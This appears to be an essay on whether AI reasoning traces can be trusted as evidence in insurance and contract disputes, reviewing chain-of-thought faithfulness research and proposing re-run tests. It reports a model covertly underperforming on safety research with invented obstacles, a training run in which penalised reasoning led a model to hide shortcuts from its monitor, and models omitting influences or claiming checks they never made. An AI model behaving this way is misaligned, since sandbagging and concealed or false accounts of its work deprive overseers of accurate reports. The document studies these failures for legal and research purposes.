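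Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava think the usual test, which fails an explanation for not mentioning a cue, is too strict. They showed that a cue can shape the written steps without being named in them, as Exame reports. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the usual test passed other measures of faithfulness. Their point is fair if the aim is to find out whether the written steps contributed to the answer. It does not help a company under the process limb, because an irrelevant matter that shapes the written steps has still affected the decision.

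### The trace and the letter

Raw traces are still worth insisting on, because the answers that follow them can be much less informative. Young searched the traces and the answers for words connected with the cue. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the answers.

Young interprets this as models suppressing in their answers what they had recognised in their reasoning. That may be too strong, since the instructions told the models to select exactly one answer and gave them no reason to discuss what had influenced it. A word search is also a crude measure. Still, a claimant who has only the refusal letter is much like someone who reads only the answers. The trace might refer plainly to the cost of the benefit even if the letter does not. If it does, the company will have trouble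 explaining the reference away, although the reference alone would not prove that the cost affected the decision.

### Training a model to write presentable reasons

A company's own training can make a model's traces less reliable as evidence. Suppose an insurer trains a model further, and its staff mark down every trace that mentions the cost of a claim. The model might stop taking cost into account, or it might only stop mentioning cost while cost still affects its answers. Staff who read only the traces couldn't tell which had happened.

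Something similar happened at Google by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good mark without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

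In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But it shows why an insurer that trained its model this way could not rely on the cleaner traces. The model would be less likely to mention cost when cost had influenced it, so the traces would be weaker evidence than the old ones. The insurer might also have to disclose the marking instructions, which would show that staff had penalised references to cost without checking whether cost still influenced the model.

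The AI blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google says it avoids training its models directly against the software that monitors their reasoning. A company that wants its reasoning traces to be useful in court has the same reason not to grade them. It can grade the decisions instead, and check separately whether irrelevant facts change them.

Most companies will write instructions for a model rather than train it. An instruction never to mention cost would probably keep cost out of the letter more reliably than out of the trace. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an experiment that gave models rules about their reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. Most of the models followed such rules less than 10% of the time. When the rules applied to the final answer instead, success rates were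 between 37.8% and 69.3%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted in its reasoning that it had slipped, and then used it four more times.

A company that tells its system to keep cost out of its reasons may end up with a trace that mentions cost and a letter that doesn't. The claimant could use this difference, along with the instruction, to argue that the company was hiding its real reason. The company might only have wanted to stop the model from discussing a topic irrelevant to the claim, but removing the cost figure from the file would be safer than giving the instruction.

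Newer models may be better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can both increase this control. The earlier experiment, by contrast, found that one form of reinforcement learning sharply reduced it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, but no one knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. A lawyer should therefore look for results on the exact model in the case.

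Training can also make traces more complete. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes a method that trains a model to acknowledge cues that influence it. The researchers then rewarded models for following misleading cues. All the models learned to follow them, but those with the extra training almost always acknowledged this in their traces, while the others usually left it out. A company that could show its model had similar training would have a better argument that a trace mentioning no improper influence is evidence that there was none. It would also have to show that the effect carried over to claims files, and that the model had not simply learned to report every cue as an influence.

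### From exam questions to contract files

A contract decision differs from these experiments in several ways, and some of the differences favour the company.

The cues in the experiments usually specified an answer. The cost of a benefit does not, so it may influence a model less. But if it does influence the model, the model may be no more likely to mention it than to mention those cues. The stereotypes in Turpin's experiment did not specify an answer either, and the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

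Some of the cues were also arguably relevant. A student who doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question would be sensible to accept a Stanford professor's answer. Likewise, an employer deciding how a man died may, and should, rely on a pathologist's opinion. An experiment can show that a model left out an influence, but the court has to decide whether the influence was improper.

METR (2025) describes Google DeepMind research which found that traces are more faithful when a task is hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning to complete it. This gives some reason to trust the trace in a case that depends on a chain of dates and deadlines, but less reason where the complaint is about an irrelevant matter, which can affect an answer without any written steps.

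During ordinary work, OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra adding unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capability work. In most of the original work sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The task description seems to have changed how well the model worked, and a reader of the traces would usually not have known. A label in a claims file, such as "repeat complainer", could perhaps also affect a model's work without appearing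 in the trace as an influence.

The experiments may also overstate the problem a little. Young compared a single run without the cue to a single run with it. A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, and if the new answer matches the cue, Young counts it as influenced, even though the trace is right not to mention the cue. Young's sixth cue, which only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The answer changed in 186 of almost 6,000 runs. That many chance switches would barely affect the result for the professor cue. The cue about an earlier conversation changed only 650 answers, however, so chance could explain a fair part of the low rate at which traces mentioned it.

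### What a rate says about one trace

If a model acknowledges a cue in 25% of the cases where the cue has an effect, there is a 75% chance that a trace will be clean when something irrelevant influenced the decision. The court wants to know the chance that something irrelevant influenced the decision when the trace is clean. A claimant's lawyer who told the court that there is a 75% chance that this clean trace hides something would be confusing the two probabilities, which is a version of the prosecutor's fallacy.

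In an invented example, an insurer's AI system refuses 1,000 claims, and the cost of the claim influenced 300 of those decisions. The system mentions cost only when cost influenced the decision. If it acknowledges that influence 25% of the time, it mentions cost in 75 traces, and cost influenced 225 of the other 925 decisions, or about 24%. If it acknowledges the influence 90% of the time, it leaves cost out of 730 traces, and cost influenced 30 of those decisions, or about 4%.

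In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that the irrelevant matter influenced and *d* is the acknowledgement rate, the chance that it influenced a decision with a clean trace is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The chance in this example was 30% before anyone read the trace. A clean trace from the first model barely changes that, but one from the second is quite good evidence for the company. So a clean trace can be useful evidence, depending on which model produced it.

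In a real case, the parties will rarely know either number. The published rates come from other models, other cues and exam questions. A company could estimate the numbers for its own system, ideally before any lawsuit, by adding irrelevant facts to old claims and recording the results. But these estimates would be averages, and the refusals that reach court are not a random sample, because people are more likely to sue over decisions that look wrong. An average also cannot show whether the cost of the benefit affected the decision to refuse this claimant. Investigating that requires changing the cost in the claimant's file and running the system again.

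Reading the trace may also make a reader less alert to other evidence. Exame reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The test was a simulation, and OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped reveal problems that the actions alone did not. Nobody appears to have run the test on judges or lawyers, but a lawyer could guard against the effect by reading the inputs and action logs before the trace.

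## When the trace cites matters that made no difference

A trace can also be unsound, citing matters that had no effect on the answer, like the weather in the imagined trace on the *Braganza* file. This can happen when a model settles on an answer early and then writes a balanced discussion that doesn't change it. Experiments suggest this is common when a question is easy or calls for a quick judgment, and less common when the model needs written steps to reach an answer.

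### Cutting the trace short

An early way to test whether reasoning affected a model's answer was to interfere with the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a large model of the time and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces for each question, most three to six sentences long, and ran two main tests.

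- They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer at once.
- They had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, deleted everything after it, and let the original model carry on from there.

Each time, they checked whether the answer differed from the original. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

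In one of the algebra problems, the model's answer did depend on the trace. The problem describes an invented country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It did not return to the right answer, even though the question still gave the correct figure of 24%.

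Other tests suggested that when reasoning improved accuracy, the improvement came from its content. Rewording the traces made little difference to accuracy, and replacing them with rows of dots gave no benefit over answering directly. Larger models relied less on their reasoning in most tasks, probably because they could answer more of the questions without it. A company that upgrades to a larger model may therefore get better decisions but less informative traces.

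That model is long obsolete, and the results of inserting mistakes are harder to interpret than they look. If altering a trace changes the answer, the model used the altered trace, but this does not show that the original trace had affected the answer.

### Plausible reasons for contradictory answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. Exactly one question in each pair had the answer Yes. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times, and the researchers did not edit the traces.

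Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered No. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents are not south of one another in any practical sense, and again answered No. It answered No in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Either trace might seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

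The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far better on one version than the other, and its mistakes matched a general leaning towards Yes or No on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. Models trained to reason had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget.

Some of these contradictions may be innocent, since rewording a question can lead a model to recall different facts. But in about 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed only the argument.

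Low rates on questions of fact are only partly reassuring for a contract dispute. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fault is harder to detect in matters of judgment, where several arguments may be valid. Suppose an insurer's model answers No both when asked whether a policyholder's false statement was innocent and when asked whether it was dishonest. The two answers may reflect the same leaning towards No, or they may be a correct application of the burden of proof, if the evidence is too thin to establish either.

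More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it had a much larger reasoning allowance. On some questions, the model declined to answer with the short allowance because it lacked information, but with the larger one it wrote for longer and invented reasons for a Yes or a No. This could matter under a clause like the one in *Braganza*, which required BP to pay if BP could not reach a conclusion.

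The same researchers also studied hard mathematics problems. One was to find the whole numbers *n* for which an equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering without its extended reasoning mode, tried a single example for *n* = 2 and saw that it failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for 2 or above. The answer was right, but the model had carried out no such examination. In a fresh conversation, it recognised the step as invalid. In *UK Acorn*, Markel also claimed in its letter to have "considered the matter carefully", and a court should give the phrase no more credit in a trace than it had there.

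### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Before a model writes a word, its internal calculations may contain signs that it has already settled on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for these signs in five small models, using four kinds of yes-or-no question.

1. They gave a model 500 questions and saved its internal numbers at the last token before it began to reason.
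2. They separated the questions it went on to answer Yes from those it answered No, averaged the numbers for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, which researchers call a direction, is a pattern that distinguishes a coming Yes from a coming No.
3. They used that pattern to predict the model's answers to 500 new questions.
4. They then added the pattern to the model's internal numbers as it wrote, or subtracted it, to see whether the answer changed. This is called steering.

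They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen Yes case matches the pattern better than a randomly chosen No case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a separate test, they replaced the reasoning with dots or with a version that pointed to the wrong answer.

| Question | AUC before any reasoning | Answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
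|---|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The ranges cover the five models. The questions about social behaviour are the closest to a contractual judgment, and the models' answers to them were almost perfectly predictable before any reasoning. Removing the reasoning hardly ever changed those answers. The models also had an early answer to the anachronism questions and did not need their own reasoning, but they often changed that answer when given a misleading version of the reasoning.

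Steering often reversed a correct answer, and did so more often than a push of the same size in an unrelated direction. The written reasoning often changed to support the new answer. One model, steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that he is a basketball player. Another had called "telling on people" inappropriate, but after steering it described the same behaviour as whistleblowing and called it commendable. A lawyer could easily expose the mistake about Messi, but the second trace is much harder to attack because it contains only a favourable description. In other cases, the model stated the right facts but drew the opposite conclusion.

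Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token, including those of the final answer, so the steering may have partly changed the answer directly. The results also may not carry over to the models that companies now use. When the researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason, its answers were much less predictable on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suggest that more of the decision happens in the trace in such models.

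### Second thoughts that change nothing

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found early answers in reasoning models too. They studied how four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, decide whether to refuse a request as harmful, which, like a decision on honesty, has two possible outcomes. They could predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95.

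They also cut traces off after the first fifth and generated eight answers from each. The eight nearly always agreed. Every model scored below 0.2 on a measure of disagreement where answers chosen by coin toss would score 0.875. Even so, turning the reasoning on changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

The most useful test for a lawyer measured whether a change of direction in the trace affected the outcome. The researchers took 500 requests, generated four traces for each, and had other models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither way. Between 15% and 34% of the traces changed direction at least once. For each change, the researchers generated 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.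 When a change did have an effect, it nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

A passage beginning "on the other hand, he may have gone on deck to look at the sea" is one such change of direction, and a judge might well take it as a sign of an open mind. In these four models, most such passages made no measurable difference. The result may partly be specific to this subject, because developers train models heavily on which requests to refuse, and a model may respond to a harmful request almost automatically. Models don't get the same training on questions such as whether a surveyor lied to his insurer. Ri and colleagues also point out that some requests are so clear that deciding immediately is not a fault.

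### A trace that covers the right topics

A company might argue that its trace is reliable because it covers the ideas the model uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested a similar claim on five models. They recorded each model's internal state when it answered a question directly, and again when it answered after writing out its reasoning. To see which concepts were active both times, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal numbers into many distinct features, and treated each feature as a concept.

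To measure how much the shared concepts mattered, they removed them from the direct answer and recorded the fall in its probability:

Δ*p* = P(answer with the internal state intact) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed)

The overlap was generally high, but it hardly predicted the effect. Of the cases with above-average overlap, about 54% also had an above-average effect, when chance alone would give 50%. (The averages here are medians.)

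Removing the shared concepts reduced the answer's probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most active concepts, while removing other concepts at random had very little effect. So the answer depended on concepts that were also active after the reasoning, but the amount of overlap was a poor indicator of how strongly it depended on them. Some of the important concepts did not appear in the words of the trace.

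A lawyer who checks whether a trace mentions the relevant matters is using a cruder version of the overlap measure, based only on the words. If even the better version is such weak evidence of what drove the answer, a trace that mentions every relevant matter should carry little weight with a court. But the experiment measured the model's state as it answered, so it can't show whether a particular paragraph in the trace had an effect.

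### Reasons written for a known answer

In all these experiments the model wrote its reasoning before its answer, but a model can also write reasons for an answer it has been given. A manager who has already decided to refuse a claim might ask a model to write the reasons. Some AI developers do much the same to produce training material. They have questions and good answers but no reasoning steps, so they show a model both and ask it to write the steps. In the notation used earlier, the model normally writes a trace *r* after seeing only the file *q*, with probability P(*r* | *q*). Here it has also seen the answer *a*, so the probability is P(*r* | *q*, *a*).

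Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far such reasoning depends on the answer. One measure was simply how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. Another looked at the writing process. If *H* stands for the model's uncertainty about the next token, the dependence is the average over the whole trace of

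*H*(next token | *q*, text so far) − *H*(next token | *q*, *a*, text so far)

If having the answer makes the model's prediction of each next word much more confident, the answer is guiding the text, even where it doesn't appear in the text. A third measure was how much easier it was to predict the answer with the finished reasoning than without it.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the shared words but made the writing process depend more on the answer. The researchers compare this to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of something have to keep checking for it. That comparison is speculative, but the measurement suggests that judging reasoning by its surface can mislead, because text that appears to work towards a conclusion with an open mind may depend on that conclusion more than text that announces it.

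Another method, in which the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as planning, retrieving facts and drawing an inference, and then filled it in, did better. It reduced all three kinds of dependence. An insurer could adopt this method, but the resulting reasons would still be written for a decision already made.

In litigation, the record of the model's inputs should show whether the company gave the model its decision in advance. If the instructions include the words "we are declining this claim", the trace is evidence of how a model defends a refusal, but it provides almost no evidence of how the company decided to refuse. Keeping a provisional decision out of the file is safer than telling the model to ignore it, as is also true of the cost of a claim.

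### When the written steps do the work

Other evidence, from larger models, supports the companies. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on easy questions, which mostly require recall, and on graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At points along each trace, they tried to predict the final answer from the model's internal state. They also asked another model, which could read only the text so far, whether the reasoning had reached an answer. If the internal state predicts the answer long before the text shows it, much of the text is for show.

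The measure was the gap between how fast the two kinds of prediction improved over the trace. For DeepSeek R1 the gap was 0.417 on easy questions and 0.012 on hard ones, so on hard questions the text kept pace almost exactly with the model's internal progress. For GPT-OSS-120B the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was also more informative on hard questions, though much of it still seems to have been for show.

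Two of DeepSeek R1's traces show the difference. When the model was asked what "New World Order" meant, its internal state indicated over 90% confidence in its answer from the start, but it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. When asked about a line of Python code, it first favoured the answer that was correct for an older version of the language. At step 38 it noticed that the question specified Python 3, and its internal state and written answer changed at about the same time, so this trace fairly records a mistake and its correction.

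Boppana and colleagues found that expressions of doubt or sudden insight were a little over twice as common, per step, in traces where the model had not been highly confident throughout. This is more encouraging than Ri and colleagues' finding about second thoughts, but both results can be right, because Boppana and colleagues counted how often such passages appeared and did not find that they consistently came before or after a change in the model's internal state. A change of mind in a trace is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure, and weaker evidence that the passage affected the decision.

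The results on hard questions fit the Google DeepMind research that METR described, in which traces were more faithful when a model needed them to complete the task. But a trace that a model needs can still be wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), an experiment with school mathematics, models with swapped traces lost their accuracy only on large problems, which suggests that the written steps mattered there. Even so, right answers often came with invalid working, and this became more common as the problems got harder.

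Written deliberation can also affect moral choices. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) gave two models an incentive to act against their own stated judgment. The models broke the norm less often when they were first asked to think about what was at stake than when they were given an unrelated thinking task of the same length. The reduction was about 70% for Llama-3.1 and a little over a quarter for OLMo-3, though part of the effect on OLMo-3 came just from naming the norm.

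### Which kind of problem is a contractual discretion?

Written reasoning improves a model's accuracy mainly in mathematics and formal logic. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning gave small gains or made results worse in most other subjects. It can hurt performance on tasks where people also do better by relying on intuition.

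But a trace may influence an answer without improving it. One question set in the 2023 experiment came from a Chinese civil service examination in logical reasoning. Writing out the steps raised the model's accuracy on that set by only one percentage point, but its answers depended on the trace more than in any other set except algebra. So neither a company nor a claimant can assume that a system's traces did nothing just because the system is equally accurate without them.

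Most contractual decisions combine several kinds of problem. In *UK Acorn*, the decision-maker had to identify which lenders the surveyors had worked for, apply Markel's definition of sub-prime to each one, and compare the result with what the surveyors had said before each renewal. A model might well need to write those steps down. The decision-maker then had to decide whether the false statement was dishonest, which looks more like the judgments about acceptable behaviour that the small models had made before they began to write. A trace could therefore be good evidence of how the model applied the definition but poor evidence of how it judged honesty.

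*Braganza* is harder to classify. BP missed a short chain of reasoning that led from the planned engine work to a careless moment at the railings. A model may need to write this chain out before it treats an accident as a real possibility. But a model that already favoured suicide as the explanation could write the same chain and then dismiss it. No published experiment appears to have tested files like these, so an expert who classifies the problem for a court is offering an opinion by analogy.

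Evaluative language in a trace deserves particular suspicion. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined how 13 models explained their choices in moral dilemmas. Nearly all the explanations used the language of mature, principled reasoning, whatever the model or dilemma, and some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. A statement in a trace that the system fairly balanced the family's interests against the company's may therefore be a matter of style.

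### An early answer is not a closed mind

A system that settles its answer before writing its trace may still have considered the evidence, because a model processes the whole file before it writes the first word. This weakens a claimant's argument that such a system has considered nothing, like Mr Willoughby, who believed in another man's guilt before assessing any evidence. When Ri and colleagues looked for signs of the coming decision while a model was still reading a request, they found only weak ones until near the end, where the signs became much stronger. The decision therefore came before the writing, but after the model had read most of the request. An experienced claims handler may likewise see the answer on reading the file and write out the reasons afterwards.

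Reasons that a model writes after it has settled on an answer may still be accurate. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with strong prior beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

An early answer does undermine the use of the trace as proof. If the model did any weighing, it did so in unrecorded calculations, and the trace is at best a later description of them. A trace can list every matter that a court would call obviously relevant even though none of them affected the decision. The company may reply that it was free to give those matters no weight, but only a party that has considered them has that freedom, and the list does not establish that the company considered them.

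An expert can sometimes test whether a particular passage affected the answer. If the company uses an open-weight model and kept the raw trace, the expert could cut the trace off just before the paragraph on the weather and generate 100 answers, then generate 100 more from just after it. If the model finds suicide equally often both times, the paragraph probably had no effect. For a trace that relies on a contract clause, the expert could adapt a method from *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which keeps the facts the same, replaces the legal rule or contractual obligation with an unrelated one, and checks whether the verdict changes. Few companies that use a hosted model could run the paragraph test, because they never receive the raw trace.

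Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. This helps a claimant who finds a serious mistake in a trace, such as a misread date or a clause from the wrong policy. But the passage containing the mistake may have had no effect on the decision. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls such passages "decorative-thinking" steps. A company could then argue that the mistake made no difference, but it would have to admit that part of its own trace was decorative.

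## Testing one decision by running it again with changed facts

An expert can run a re-run test with only the case file and access to the same system. Testing a single paragraph of the trace requires the raw trace, which few companies hold. In a re-run test, the expert gives the system the original case and a version with one fact changed or removed, many times each, and compares how often the system refuses. If it refuses less often when an irrelevant fact is removed, that fact was influencing its decisions, regardless of what the trace contains.

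### The procedure

1. Fix the system. Use the model version, instructions, settings and documents in the decision record. If the system searched a database, replay the results it received then, because a new search might find the refusal letter.
2. List the relevant and irrelevant matters before running anything, if possible with the other side's agreement. An expert who chooses the list afterwards can report only the changes that helped.
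3. For each matter, write a version of the file that changes that matter and nothing else.
4. Run the original file and each version many times, starting a fresh conversation every time.
5. Count the refusals for each version. Also count how many traces of the original file mention each matter. If the provider withholds raw traces, summaries will have to do.
6. Compare the effect of each matter with how often the traces mention it.

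Step 5 needs a rule about what counts as a mention, and researchers use different ones. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) count a trace that dismisses a fact as "not a factor", but not one that merely restates it. An expert should record dismissals separately, because a fact can still affect the answer even when the trace dismisses it.

Running each version once proves very little, since a model's random choice of words can change the decision. Setting the temperature to zero, where a provider allows it, doesn't fully solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider's servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation has little effect when the model gives a token a probability near 0 or 1, but a large effect between 0.2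 and 0.8. Decisions where the model is almost evenly split between options are therefore the hardest to reproduce.

Exact repetition is possible with an open-weight model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how engineers at Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, although the model then processed about 61.5% less text in a given time. An exact repeat could help to prove that a disclosed trace is genuine. But even a trivial edit to the file can change the words that follow, so the expert would still need many runs to show what influenced the decision.

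Results also vary when nothing has changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends measuring and reporting this background variation. An expert could do this by running the original file in two batches and comparing the results. In the paper's audit of four open-weight models, the one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single patient's name. An expert should therefore write an important change in several ways.

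### An invented insurance dispute

This example is loosely based on *UK Acorn v Markel*, with invented figures. A surveyor told its insurer that it did no work for sub-prime lenders, which was untrue. The insurer must overlook the false statement if it was innocent. An AI system decides that the statement was dishonest and refuses cover.

The parties argue about two matters in the file. Before renewing the policy, the surveyor had told the insurer about a claim by a lender it described as sub-prime. This is relevant because someone trying to hide work for sub-prime lenders would hardly have mentioned the claim. The surveyor had also notified the insurer late about an unrelated claim, but that is irrelevant to its honesty. An expert runs each version of the file 200 times.

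| Version of the file | Refusals in 200 runs | Refusal rate | Change in percentage points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 164 | 82% | | |
| Disclosure removed | 168 | 84% | +2 | −5 to +9 |
| Disclosure made much stronger | 96 | 48% | −34 | −43 to −25 |
| Late notice removed | 122 | 61% | −21 | −30 to −12 |

The disclosure appears as a reason for or against refusing in 190 of the 200 traces for the original file (95%), and the late notice does in 6 (3%).

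The interval shows which true differences are reasonably compatible with the counts. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *n* is the number of runs of each version, it is approximately

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

For the late notice, the difference is 0.61 − 0.82 = −0.21. The square root is √[(0.82 × 0.18)/200 + (0.61 × 0.39)/200], or about 0.044, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.086. The fall is therefore 21 percentage points, give or take 8.6. For the removed disclosure, the same calculation gives a rise of 2 points, give or take 7.4.

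So the late notice made this system more likely to refuse, but that effect appears in almost none of the traces, even though it is what would help the surveyor most. Someone who ran each version only once would probably have missed the effect. The chance that both runs would end in refusal is 0.82 × 0.61, or about 50%. There is also an 11% chance (0.18 × 0.61) that the system would refuse only when the late notice was missing, which would wrongly suggest that the notice made refusal less likely.

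The insurer's barrister should ask how many matters the expert tested. If ten matters have no effect and the expert tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Arcuschin and colleagues guard against this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of matters tested. With ten matters, the interval for the late notice would widen to a fall of between about 9 and 33 points, which still excludes zero.

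### When removing a matter changes nothing

The result for the disclosure is harder to interpret because its interval includes both zero and a 9-point reduction in the refusal rate. The expert would need about 2,700 runs of each version to narrow this invented interval to 2 points either way. The audit of pain management had the same problem. It detected no racial or sex difference in decisions about opioids, but it could not rule out gaps of about 20 points on six of its cases, and it warns that failing to detect a difference is not evidence that none exists.

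Even a precise result of zero would have two possible explanations. The system may have ignored the disclosure, which would make the 190 traces that cite it unsound. Or it may have considered the disclosure but found the evidence of dishonesty too strong.

The stronger version of the file helps to show whether the system gave the surveyor's openness little weight or didn't consider it at all. Suppose that in this version the surveyor had written to the insurer three times, listed all its sub-prime clients and asked whether they affected its cover. The system then refuses in only 48% of runs, so it does respond to evidence of openness. It is therefore more believable that the system considered the single disclosure in the real file and gave it little weight. If the refusal rate had stayed near 82%, it would be hard to maintain that the system had weighed the surveyor's openness at all.

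This supports the insurer but does not prove its case, because a system might notice three letters and overlook one. An expert could test several versions of increasing strength to see where the refusal rate starts to fall. If the real clue requires an inference, as the Waterman claim did in *UK Acorn*, a version that states the inference but adds no new fact is also worth testing. If stating that the claimant is a sub-prime lender changes the decision, the system had probably failed to work that out from the name.

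The stronger version also shouldn't be so strong that it would change almost any decision. A letter from the underwriter confirming that he had known everything all along would do that, so a changed decision would show little. The expert should strengthen the facts rather than the tone. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models acting as jurors in criminal cases. Wu kept the facts of each case the same and varied the defendant's background and statement in court, as well as the juror's ideology. More emotional statements could make the verdict harsher, and Wu suggests that the simulated jurors may have treated emotion as a sign of guilt.

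Some systems record findings, such as whether the insured concealed anything, before they reach a decision. A matter may change one of these findings even if it doesn't change the refusal, which would be good evidence that the system weighed it. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of insurance claims that differ in a known fact. It checks whether the right findings change, the others stay the same, and the decision and payout follow from the findings. The models often failed to carry their findings through to the end. A system could therefore handle a disclosure properly at one stage but fail to take it into account at the next. An expert shouldn't ask for such findings if the original system didn't produce them, because the request would change the system under test.

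### Comparing effects with mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a single score to compare what influences a model with what it mentions. They had a second model list the matters in each question and write versions of it with one matter removed or replaced. They then collected 50 answers to each version.

To measure the effect of a matter, they compared the model's answers before and after the change:

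effect = Σ P(answer | changed file) × ln[P(answer | changed file) ÷ P(answer | original file)]

The sum covers all possible answers, and the effect is zero if the change leaves their probabilities the same. In the insurance example, the effect of removing the late notice is 0.61 × ln(0.61/0.82) + 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.18), or about 0.12. For the disclosure, it is about 0.001. If a matter had more than one alternative value, its effect was the average across those values.

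The mention rate is the share of explanations that imply the matter influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the mention rates. A score near 1 means matters appear in the explanations in proportion to their influence, and a negative score means less influential matters tend to appear more often.

They tested three models, all since superseded, on 30 questions designed to elicit social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams.

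| Model | Score on stereotype questions | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the uncertainty is large. The score of 0.30, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59.

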